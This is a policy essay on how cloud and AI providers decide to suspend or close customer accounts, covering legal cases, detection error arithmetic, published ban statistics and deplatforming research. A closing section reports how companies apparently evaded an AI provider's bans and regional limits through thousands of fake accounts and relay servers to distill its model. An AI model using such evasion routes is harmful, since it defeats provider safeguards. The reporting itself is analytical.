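The court held that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving reasons. But if the available evidence suggests that the company was complying with the sanctions, it must prove that it was not, because the proof is usually in its own files, which the customer can't see. Gerard Hogan, the advocate general who advised the court, had wanted to require reasons, since a company could otherwise apply American policy without saying so and nobody could review its decision.

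Annulling the termination would force Telekom to keep a customer it did not want, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, including the freedom to choose one's customers. The judges held that a court could still annul the termination, provided this did not affect Telekom disproportionately. The Hamburg court would have to weigh the blocking statute's aims of protecting the EU's legal order and its interests in general against the probability and size of Telekom's losses if it kept the bank as a customer. It could also consider that Telekom had apparently never asked the Commission for an exemption.

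That comparison depends on the probability of a loss as well as its size. If a hypothetical group earns €40 billion a year in the United States, a 50% chance of losing one year's revenue there is an expected loss of €20 billion, while a one-in-a-thousand chance is an expected loss of €40 million. Telekom therefore could not win merely by showing that its group earned half its turnover in the United States. It also had to show that the United States was likely to act.

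The Hamburg court had remarked that the blocking statute does not directly aim to protect the bank, and the Luxembourg judges left the bank's own losses out of their proportionality test. They did not mention the branch's customers or staff either. Their test would treat a bank that could never replace its phone lines the same as one that could switch to a competitor the next morning. In their judgment, proportionality is a defence the provider can use to resist an order to restore service.

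A company also does not breach the blocking statute if it ends a contract for reasons unconnected with the listed laws, as is the case in most cut-offs. The statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, so it can apply to the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company but ordinarily not to the American parent.

National contract law sometimes gives customers more protection. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down part of Facebook's terms because the company had not committed to telling users in advance about a planned account suspension, giving reasons and letting them reply. The judges weighed users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business, whereas *Bank Melli* leaves the customer's interests out. However, the case concerned a social network, and a court might well expect a business customer renting cloud servers to protect its own interests.

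### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, come closest to addressing the issue but have the least force, because they create no new legal obligations. Under the principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm to human rights, and should try to prevent harm linked to their products through business relationships, even if they did not contribute to it.

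A cloud company can be linked to one harm and cause another. If a customer uses its servers to spy on dissidents, the company is linked to that harm and may be contributing to it. If the company then closes an account on which a clinic also depends, the company itself causes the interruption in medical care. Under the Principles, it has to consider both harms.

Under the official commentary, a company facing harm that arises through a business relationship should first use whatever leverage it has over the other party, and try to gain more if it has too little. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, "taking into account credible assessments of potential adverse human rights impacts of doing so". Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right afterwards. These criteria would favour a short suspension over deleting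 stored data, since a company can restore access but not deleted files.

This commentary fits cloud and AI companies fairly well, although much of it seems written for cases like a clothing brand with a bad supplier, where ending the contract might put factory workers out of a job. Cloud and AI companies have unusual leverage because they can impose milder measures before they end a contract. However, they often lack the "credible assessment" because they may not know who their downstream users are.

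Lawmakers have made parts of the Principles binding. The EU's due diligence directive of 2024, as first adopted, required large companies to ask whether suspending or ending a relationship would do manifestly more harm than the problem they were trying to solve. But the directive mainly covers suppliers and the distribution of goods, and it does not apply to a cloud company's relationships with its customers. In those relationships, investors, journalists and campaigners can still hold a provider to the Principles, but the provider can ignore them if it can withstand the criticism.

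### Suspension clauses and the Parler ruling

For most customers the contract matters more than any of this, and the provider writes it. The standard terms in force in 2025 differed in how much they limited the provider's power to suspend. Google Cloud gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage policy before it suspended them, but could act immediately to protect its network or other customers, or to obey the law. If a customer breached Microsoft's usage policy, Microsoft promised to suspend online services only as far as reasonably necessary, and to give notice unless it believed it had to act immediately. Amazon Web Services could suspend a customer immediately on notice for any breach, and could terminate the agreement whenever it had the right to suspend.

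Anthropic's commercial terms allowed it to suspend a business customer if it reasonably believed the customer or one of its users had broken certain rules. Anthropic promised to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore the service once the problem was solved, but accepted no liability for losses during the suspension.

Microsoft's promise resembles the necessity step of the proportionality test. A customer could rely on it in court, which makes it more useful than a general statement of principle. None of these clauses obliged the provider to weigh the harm to downstream users, who are not parties to the contract and usually cannot enforce it. The terms tend to hold customers responsible for what their users do, so one user's abuse can be grounds for suspending them all.

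Amazon suspended the social network Parler on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol, because it did not believe that Parler could remove violent posts effectively. Parler soon sued for breach of contract, arguing that it was entitled to 30 days to correct any breach. It also alleged that Amazon had conspired with Twitter to destroy a competitor.

On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein, of the federal court in Seattle, refused to order Amazon to restore service to Parler. The agreement contained a 30-day clause, but a separate clause allowed immediate suspension or termination, and Parler had not denied being in breach. She found the evidence of a conspiracy very weak. She also noted that the First Amendment's protection of free speech restrains the government, not private companies like Amazon.

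An American judge deciding on a temporary order must consider the hardship to each side and the public interest, so Parler's case against Amazon included something like the balancing step of a proportionality test. Judge Rothstein saw no public interest in making Amazon host violent content, and the effect on Parler's law-abiding users did not change the result. The ruling was preliminary, and that March Parler dropped the federal case and sued in state court instead. The ruling still shows that a customer who has to admit breaching a standard contract can expect little from it.

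### Liability for keeping a customer

All these duties encourage a provider to show restraint, though only weakly. Liability has the opposite effect, because a provider that has to pay for what its customers do will find it safer to cut them off, even where most of the people on an account are innocent.

The largest recent test of that pressure was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies used the firm MarkMonitor to trace illegal file sharing to IP addresses, and MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. By Cox's account, it warned a subscriber after the second notice. After further notices, it disconnected the subscriber until they responded, and then suspended service until they phoned and heard the warning. After 13 notices, Cox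 could terminate the account.

Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The appeals court agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement, but rejected a second ground of liability and sent the damages back for reassessment.

The figure of 32 terminations looks damning, especially alongside the messages Sony cited, in which Cox employees put subscribers' payments ahead of acting on the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. If that figure, which is Cox's own, is close to right, a graded system should have produced few terminations, because the milder measures had already dealt with most cases.

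Cox also told the Court that the accounts that kept attracting notices belonged to regional internet providers, universities, hotels and military housing, and that hundreds or thousands of people used each one, according to Broadband Breakfast. The US Solicitor General supported Cox, warning that people who had infringed nothing could lose their connections at hospitals, universities and coffee shops. Broadband Breakfast also reported Sony's reply that Cox's reason for keeping these subscribers was not that they were hospitals or universities. That may be true, but Cox's motives don't change what a hospital loses when it is disconnected.

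On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it.

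Sony had relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects providers from certain copyright claims if they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Sony argued that Congress would not have offered this protection unless providers could otherwise be liable. Thomas replied that the law creates a defence and does not make anyone liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. She would have let copyright owners sue providers for aiding and abetting, but thought this claim failed because Cox did not know who was infringing. A notice identified a connection, which anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, could have used. Cox knew even less about who was infringing when the connection served a regional provider, university housing, a hospital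 or a military base. She objected that the majority had left providers with no reason to act. Under the majority's rule, a company could sell a connection without risking liability even to a man who said its competitor had cut him off after years of piracy.

Only Sotomayor mentions the hospitals, as evidence of what Cox could have known. Thomas mentions households, coffee shops and dormitories to explain why an internet provider can't tell users apart. Neither asked whether disconnecting a hospital over one patient's downloads would be excessive. The ruling removed a large penalty for leaving hospitals connected, but it rests on copyright law, not proportionality, and Cox could disconnect every hospital on its network without violating it.

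Cox Communications' *U.S. Supreme Court Sides with Cox in Landmark Internet Copyright Case* (2026) celebrates the end of the music industry's hopes of "mass evictions from the internet". The practical change may be smaller. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following the 1998 rules as an extra layer of protection, and those rules still call for terminating repeat infringers. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* suggests that attention may shift to direct liability, meaning claims that the provider itself infringed. AI companies are more exposed to such claims than Cox because their models produce the output.

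In the European Union, a host that learns of illegal content can lose its protection from liability unless it quickly removes the content or disables access to it. A host that can delete a single file does not need to close the account to keep that protection, but a cloud company may be able to act only on the whole account.

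## Checking the evidence before acting on an account

Closing an innocent person's account stops no abuse, so it fails the suitability step of the proportionality test, however serious the suspected abuse. Before acting, a provider has to estimate how likely the account is to be abusive and decide whether that likelihood is high enough to justify the measure it is considering.

### What a provider can see

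Any provider with paying customers holds their names, contact details, payment details and IP addresses. These records are good evidence of stolen cards or of one person opening a batch of accounts, but much weaker evidence of what a customer does with the service. IP addresses are especially easy to misread because many people can share one. A customer who uses a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through someone else's server, can also appear to move from Frankfurt to Singapore within an hour.

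A cloud company meters its customers' computing power but may be unable to see what they compute. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. When customers do this, the company cannot read the data it stores. Confidential computing also protects data during processing, by running the program in an isolated part of the hardware that the company's staff cannot inspect. Even when the company holds the keys, its privacy terms limit when staff may look at the data. Lu thinks that US law probably allows the government to demand routine figures such as processing power or training time, but that forcing companies to open encrypted data may be unconstitutional.

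AI companies usually see more than cloud providers do, because prompts have to reach the model in readable form. But some business contracts forbid the company from keeping prompts after the model has answered, so a reviewer may have the flag but not the text that triggered it. Even a full transcript may not show the user's purpose. A request to find security holes in a program reads much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. And when requests arrive through another firm's product, fifty alarming prompts may come from one user of that product or from fifty.

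### Automated flags

Software does the first sorting because nobody can read millions of conversations. Anthropic runs several versions of its model Claude at once as classifiers during a conversation, each meant to detect one kind of violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It also takes reports from users and compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, using hashes, which are short codes computed from each file. The report's overview of these methods doesn't specify whether or when a person checks a flag before the company closes an account.

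A hash match deserves more trust than a classifier's flag because it means the image matches one already in the database, whereas a classifier estimates how closely new material resembles its training examples. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier for previously unknown images.

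### Why a good detector still bans many innocent people

Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 0.5%, or 50,000, are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If the provider bans every flagged account, it bans 47,500 abusers and 9,950 innocent customers. About 17% of the bans are wrong despite the detector's low false-positive rate, because innocent accounts far outnumber abusive ones.

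Catching more abusers hardly reduces the share of bans that are wrong. If the detector found 99% of abusers, that share would fall from 17.3% to 16.7%. Reducing the error rate on innocent accounts to 0.01% helps far more, because the provider would then ban 995 innocent customers, about 2% of all bans. The rarity of abuse matters just as much. If only 0.05% of accounts were abusive, the original detector would ban 4,750 abusers and almost 10,000 innocent customers, so about two in three bans would be wrong.

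Additional evidence can substitute for a better detector if it is independent of the evidence the provider already has. In the first example, the odds that an account is abusive are 1 to 199 before any flag. The flag is 950 times as likely on an abusive account as on an innocent one (95% against 0.1%), which raises the odds to about 4.8 to 1, a probability of 83%. A second, independent signal that is ten times as common among abusers would raise them to 48 to 1, or 98%. But one customer's VPN can produce a sudden change of country, a mismatch with the billing address and a connection from an IP address that a banned user once had. Treating these as three independent signals would count the VPN three times and overstate the odds of abuse.

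Human reviewers can supply the second signal. Suppose they clear 90% of the innocent customers the detector flagged and mistakenly clear 5% of the flagged abusers. The provider then bans 45,125 abusers and 995 innocent customers, so again about 2% of the bans are wrong. Reviewing every flag for ten minutes would take about 9,600 hours, or a year's work for five or six people.

### Anthropic's bans, appeals and reversals

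Actual error rates are hard to find, but Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned in each half-year, how many appeals it received and how many succeeded. For the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), it mentioned only violations of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. By January 2026 it had added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its supported regions policy (Anthropic, 2026), so the earlier and later counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of ban.

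| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The change of wording does not explain the eightfold jump in 2026, because the list of grounds was the same in the last two half-years. It is also unclear why appeals became three times as likely to succeed. Detection may have got worse, reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient, or the company may have begun banning a different kind of user.

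The 42,000 reversals equal about 0.4% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans, but the share of bans that were wrong could be higher, because reversals count only the innocent people who appealed and won. Someone who loses a free account may open another one instead of appealing, and a reviewer can reject a good appeal. If 17% of the bans had been wrong, as in the example above, 1.9 million innocent users would have been banned, and about 2% of them would have got their accounts back. That seems unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out. The 10.6% success rate for appeals can't be applied to all bans either, since innocent users are presumably more likely to appeal.

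The total number of bans is also hard to interpret, because many of the accounts may have belonged to programs that sign up in bulk and never appeal. Including them can make a provider's record with real people look better than it is. If 9 million of the 11.4 million were such accounts (an invented figure, as Anthropic gives no breakdown), then about 17% of the remaining 2.4 million users appealed, and nearly 2% of the 2.4 million won.

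An audit would settle much of this with little work. If Anthropic picked 1,000 bans at random, had people examine each one thoroughly and found 20 mistakes, the true error rate would very probably be between 1% and 3%. Business accounts, where a mistake can stop a whole company's work, would need a separate sample. Reviewing every ban would be impractical, because spending ten minutes on each of the 11.4 million would have kept more than 2,000 people busy for the full six months.

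Anthropic also misses abusers, or finds them late. Customers it later restricted for breaking its rules brought in an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. The company said detection takes time and that some users return through replacement accounts. So not all of the banned accounts were worthless automated sign-ups, and Anthropic loses revenue when it enforces its rules. However, the estimate relies on Anthropic's own detection and may include paying customers it restricted by mistake.

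To judge how well a provider checks evidence before banning a customer, an outsider would need the number of bans by reason and type of customer, the share that a person reviewed beforehand, and the result of a random audit. Anthropic does not publish these figures, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not appear to publish them for all bans from their AI or cloud services. Google reports how many accounts it disables over child abuse material, which is useful but covers only one kind of violation.

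Public evidence about account bans consists mostly of complaints. *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026), published in November by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, described a series of complaints from ChatGPT users, some of whom paid $200 a month. One user belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work and protected the account with a physical security key, but had recently connected through VPN servers in several regions and suspected this was why the account was banned. OpenAI told another user that the account was linked to one it had closed earlier. That user denied having any other account and said OpenAI had rejected the appeal in about an hour. Some of these users may well have broken the rules. OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had closed or given a general explanation.

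### The medical photographs and the system fault

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers. Two days later, Google disabled his account for what it described as harmful content, and he lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which was also with Google. The New York Times reported the case in August 2022, calling him Mark.

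The pictures were new, so they could not have been in a database of known images, but a classifier flagged them. Human review didn't help, because Google's reviewers saw the same pictures without the nurse's request. The company later said they had seen no rash or redness. Google reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained the contents of his account and concluded that no crime had occurred. When he sent Google the police report, it still refused to restore the account. It also pointed to an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark did not remember making.

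Google had good reason to act quickly when Mark's pictures were first flagged, because such pictures are usually child sexual abuse material. Its case for keeping his account closed is far weaker after the police, who had more evidence than the company, cleared him. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021, and nobody outside the company can say how many of those cases resembled Mark's.

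On 5 June 2026 a fault at OpenAI, unrelated to anyone's photographs or prompts, suspended an unknown number of users. OpenAI attributed the suspensions only to "an issue", and said that it was restoring access and fixing the affected subscriptions and credits. *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a log of OpenAI's updates kept by the monitoring service Pulsetic, gives the duration as 2 hours and 42 minutes. But OpenAI was still finding more affected users five hours after that supposed end, and it posted its last update almost 17 hours after the first. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) records a separate fault later that month, which cancelled some subscriptions and took about ten hours to resolve.

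An alarm that stops the system when suspensions suddenly rise might have prevented the June suspensions, while better classifiers or more thoughtful reviewers would not necessarily have done so. A list of every affected account could have let staff reverse all the suspensions together. Such faults are in one respect easier to correct than Mark's case, because the provider soon accepts that it was wrong, whereas Google had looked at the evidence twice and believed its own conclusion. Belo, the Argentine firm whose accounts Anthropic suspended in April 2026, got them back 15 hours later, after a public outcry, though Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the outcry was the reason.

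### How certain a provider should be

The required certainty depends on what the provider is about to do. Let *p* be the probability that the account is abusive, *G* the harm that the measure prevents if it is, and *H* the harm that the measure does if it is not. Acting is better than doing nothing when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or in other words when *p* > *H* ÷ (*G* + *H*).

Suppose holding a business account for a day would prevent €2,000 of fraud if the customer is a fraudster, but cost an innocent customer €100. The hold is worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above about 5%. Closing the account for good and deleting its data might prevent €5,000 of fraud but cost an innocent customer €45,000, so the provider should be at least 90% sure. The flags from the detector in the first example are right 83% of the time, which is enough to justify the hold but not the closure. With the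 lower error rate, they are right 98% of the time, which is enough to justify closure too.

The formula compares a measure with doing nothing, which makes harsh measures look more justified than they are. Suspending an account already stops the abuse there, so a provider considering closure should count only the additional benefit, and deleting the customer's data usually adds very little. Innocent people who share the account also affect the result, because a suspension harms them even when the flag is right. If a suspension would prevent €2,000 of fraud but cost them €3,000, it would not be justified even if the provider were certain about the fraudster.

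Reversibility affects *H* only if someone reverses the mistake. A hold that costs €100 a day is cheap if a reviewer looks at it the next morning, but if nobody does so for a month, it costs €3,000 and should have required much better evidence at the start. A low standard of proof for temporary measures therefore depends on a prompt review or a working appeal.

Catastrophic misuse seems to change this calculation. Providers of the most capable models worry about customers who want help with a biological weapon, and even a tiny chance of harm on that scale can outweigh the loss of an innocent person's account. Suppose that 10 of the 10 million customers are planning such an attack. Each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding with the model's help and none without it, and an attack would do €10 billion of damage. The original detector flags nine or ten of the planners and about 10,000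 innocent people, many of them presumably biologists. About 99.9% of the flags are wrong, but stopping the flagged planners would prevent about €95 million in expected damage, while a day's hold on all the flagged accounts would cost €1 million. The provider should impose the hold if it can use that day to find out who the planners are.

Closing all the accounts permanently would cost €450 million, which is more than it would save. But if each planner had a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, stopping them would be worth €950 million, more than the cost of closure. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, so a provider that may choose its own can justify either policy. Alexy's formula addresses this problem by giving a grave danger less weight when the evidence for it is weak.

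Even if the higher figure is right, closing the accounts has to work better than the hold, not just better than doing nothing. If a day's review separates most of the biologists from the planners, the provider can close a few accounts and get nearly all of the benefit with a small fraction of the harm. Closing every flagged account is defensible only if review cannot tell the two groups apart. That may sometimes happen, since a patient attacker would try to look like a graduate student. In that case, the provider could refuse help with dangerous biology to everyone it has not vetted and leave the rest of their access alone.

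## Judging whether a cut-off will reduce the harm

Even if a provider is certain that an account belongs to a fraudster, closing it achieves little when the fraudster opens another one the same evening. A cut-off that doesn't reduce the harm fails the suitability step, just as closing an innocent person's account does. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the effect:

harm prevented = harm expected without the cut-off × share of that harm that no substitute replaces

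A substitute is anything the target can use instead, such as a new account with the same provider, a rival's service, software on the target's own computer, or manual work. If the target would do €100,000 of damage with access and could still do 70% of it by other means, the cut-off prevents €30,000. The provider's records help it estimate the total damage, but the share that substitutes would still allow depends on what the target does after leaving, which the provider usually can't see. The best evidence about that share comes from research on deplatforming, the removal of people, groups or whole sites from online services.

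### Reddit's bans, inside and outside Reddit

In the summer of 2015, the discussion site Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum that ridiculed overweight people, and another forum devoted to violent racism. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) compared about 25,500 members of the two forums with the same number of users who posted in related forums, matched by account age, how much they had posted and how other users had rated their comments.

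About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of matched users. The difference was smaller for the racist forum, at 19% compared with 16%. Among members who stayed, the use of hateful words fell by 91% in one group and 81% in the other, relative to the matched users. They didn't bring the abuse into other forums. Copycat forums appeared at once, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks.

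The researchers counted 41 words they picked from the two forums, so they would have missed new slang. They also looked only at Reddit. In separate work they found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site that hosted successors to both forums. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit but had probably not made the internet any less hateful.

A later study, *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020), followed two communities from Reddit to the websites they set up when Reddit acted against them. These were r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who believed their looks condemned them to loneliness. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it, using more than six million posts. Daily posts fell by about 55% in the Trump community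 and 73% in the incel community, and both attracted fewer newcomers.

Individual users also posted less. Among people who kept the same username, the most active quarter wrote about 75% fewer posts than before. Part of that drop is probably a statistical effect, because people selected for heavy posting in one period tend to post less in the next. The drop is still evidence against the fear that a ban makes the most committed members more active.

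The tone of the Trump forum did get worse. Among posts that mentioned its usual targets, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42% relative to the earlier average. The change for r/Incels was not significant. Even if the 42% rise had applied to every post on the Trump forum, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by about a third, because 0.45 × 1.42 is roughly 0.64. But a smaller and angrier group might do more damage offline. The study did not measure that, and it followed each community to only one new site.

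The effect of a ban also depends on where users go next. Former members of r/fatpeoplehate and of a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, according to *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) notes that Voat was tiny when the r/fatpeoplehate members arrived in 2015, but had grown and already had several QAnon communities when the QAnon members arrived in 2018. A ban may therefore achieve less once a rival service is well established.

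Some people may not look for a substitute. After Reddit banned two anti-feminist forums, more of their users began posting in a support forum for people leaving such movements, according to *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025). Activity in the support forum rose by an estimated 88% after one ban and 65% after the other. Some of these users may have come to argue rather than to recover, but the finding suggests that not everyone moves somewhere worse.

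### Parler and Kiwi Farms

Parler was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021 after losing its hosting. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared 344 Parler users with 652 users of similar fringe sites, before and during the shutdown. The data came from Americans who were paid to let a research company track their internet use.

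On phones, the probability that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 17.6 percentage points, while the probability of visiting another fringe site, such as Gab or Rumble, rose by 15.9 points. On desktop computers, the first probability fell by 7.4 points and the second rose by 10.9. Activity across all fringe sites, including Parler, did not change significantly, so in terms of the formula, substitutes replaced nearly all of the lost Parler activity.

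This is stronger evidence than a count of posts, because it includes people who only read. However, the sample was small, the weeks after the Capitol riot were unusual, and a visit to a fringe site is not in itself a harm. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that posts by Parler's existing users became less toxic after it adopted stricter rules, although some users had left for other fringe sites. If pressure from suppliers led to those rules, it may have reduced harm in a way that visit counts would not show.

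The campaign against Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people, lasted longer and involved more companies. In August 2022 a Canadian trans activist whom members had targeted began urging technology companies to drop the forum. On 3 September Cloudflare withdrew its protection against DDoS attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it fails. A Russian competitor withdrew two days later, and other suppliers followed, including several of the world's largest network operators. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) traced the results in *No Easy Way Out*, using 10 million forum posts, the forum's Telegram channels and estimates of its web traffic.

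Kiwi Farms went completely offline for about a week in September 2022 and another in October. Its owner found new suppliers and eventually hosted it through his own company. Members talked on Telegram while it was down and soon returned, and hardly anyone seems to have moved to the main rival forum. At the end of the year, posts, active users and traffic were all down by about half.

About 87% of casual members left, but only half of the core members did. Core members made up about 9% of all members and had written 80% of the posts. The publicity also drew in nearly 1,500 newcomers, whose posts were at first more toxic than those of existing members. Vu and colleagues had no data on offline harassment, but if core members do most of it, it probably fell by less than half. The forum later regained its former level of activity for a time, and in 2023 it moved mainly to the dark web, where fewer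 people are likely to come across it.

Cloudflare's withdrawal also took offline a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand that happened to use the same hosting company. Few people will have minded, but the same thing could have happened to a clinic.

### Twitter after the Capitol riot

Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts in the days after the riot of 6 January 2021. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, studied a panel of more than 500,000 users. Only 1,361 of them lost their accounts, but they had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*.

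Misinformation then fell among people who had followed the banned accounts as well as among the banned users themselves. Many others who had spread it left Twitter voluntarily. Banning a few prolific accounts can thus reduce misinformation well beyond those accounts, because their followers have less to pass on. But McCabe and colleagues could not determine the size of the effect, because the ban came so soon after the riot, which itself changed what people posted.

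Their study also covered only Twitter. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the Parler study, said in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) that more misinformation on other platforms might offset the reduction. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) found that users banned from Twitter were more active on the fringe network Gettr, and stayed there longer, than similar users who still had Twitter accounts. That comparison covered only verified users, who tend to have followers to bring with them.

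Others may also take the place of those who are cut off. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that after Twitter removed accounts, the tweets of related right-wing commentators became 88% more viral. However, *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that attention to banned influencers fell across the internet, which suggests that a banned celebrity can't simply move their audience elsewhere.

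The opinions of users who remain after a cut-off may become more extreme for a while. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) compares the news shared by 1,778 Twitter users with the news shared by similar Reddit users. The Twitter users shifted towards the extremes immediately after the ban, then drifted back towards the centre over the following year, while the Reddit users did neither. The drift back may partly reflect users leaving, since fewer of the conservative users were still active by April 2022.

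### Losing a tool instead of an audience

Most of the bans that worked did so by taking away an audience. An audience is hard to replace because thousands of people have to move to the same new place. Someone who uses an AI model to write scam emails doesn't need anyone else to move, and may only have to change one line of code to switch to another company's model. The Reddit and Twitter results therefore probably overstate what a model provider can achieve by closing an account.

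Parler and Kiwi Farms are better guides for cloud companies, because both sites lost infrastructure and replaced it within weeks. The closest precedent for removing a harmful tool is probably the campaign against "booters", services that carry out DDoS attacks for a fee. In December 2018 law enforcement agencies seized 15 domains and put eight booters out of business immediately. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), such operations considerably reduced activity, but often only briefly, because customers moved to other booters.

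Inconvenience still deters some people. Most casual members of Kiwi Farms didn't return, and a bored teenager who loses one booter may not bother to find another, though a professional criminal will. Cut-offs of this kind deter the least determined users, so the number of abusers can fall much more than the harm does.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The best-documented attempts to get around AI bans involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic forbids competitors to use Claude for it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but this restriction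 had not kept the companies out.

A larger campaign followed within months. Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) reports. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach. Closing one account would have removed about 0.004% of the operation. To have much effect, Anthropic had to find the whole network, and a search that links accounts by shared traits can also flag honest customers.

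By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The seven again included DeepSeek and Moonshot. They may have returned through replacement accounts, as some of Anthropic's restricted customers do, but Anthropic could also have been counting their earlier campaigns.

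Users can also hide behind a relay server, which passes on requests from people in China so that the AI company sees the relay instead of the person. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000 such servers in its headline but just over 10,800 in its summary. Either figure would mean a substantial trade. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells access to leading American models in China. Customers who respect the regional limit therefore lose the service completely, but those willing to break the rules can still buy access from a reseller.

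Enforcement may still reduce harm despite these failures. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. Applied to 28.8 million exchanges, a 90% cut would leave 2.9 million and a 99% cut would leave 290,000, a tenfold difference. The estimate is also Anthropic's own and leaves out any distillers the company hasn't detected. Distillation is unusually well suited to enforcement because it takes huge numbers of requests, whereas someone who wants a single answer about a poison needs only one account that works once.

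Acting early also matters more here than in most cases. A finished copy belongs to the company that made it, and Anthropic cannot switch it off or recall the data. Anthropic argues that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If their makers release them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, any other abuser whom a provider later cuts off can use them instead.

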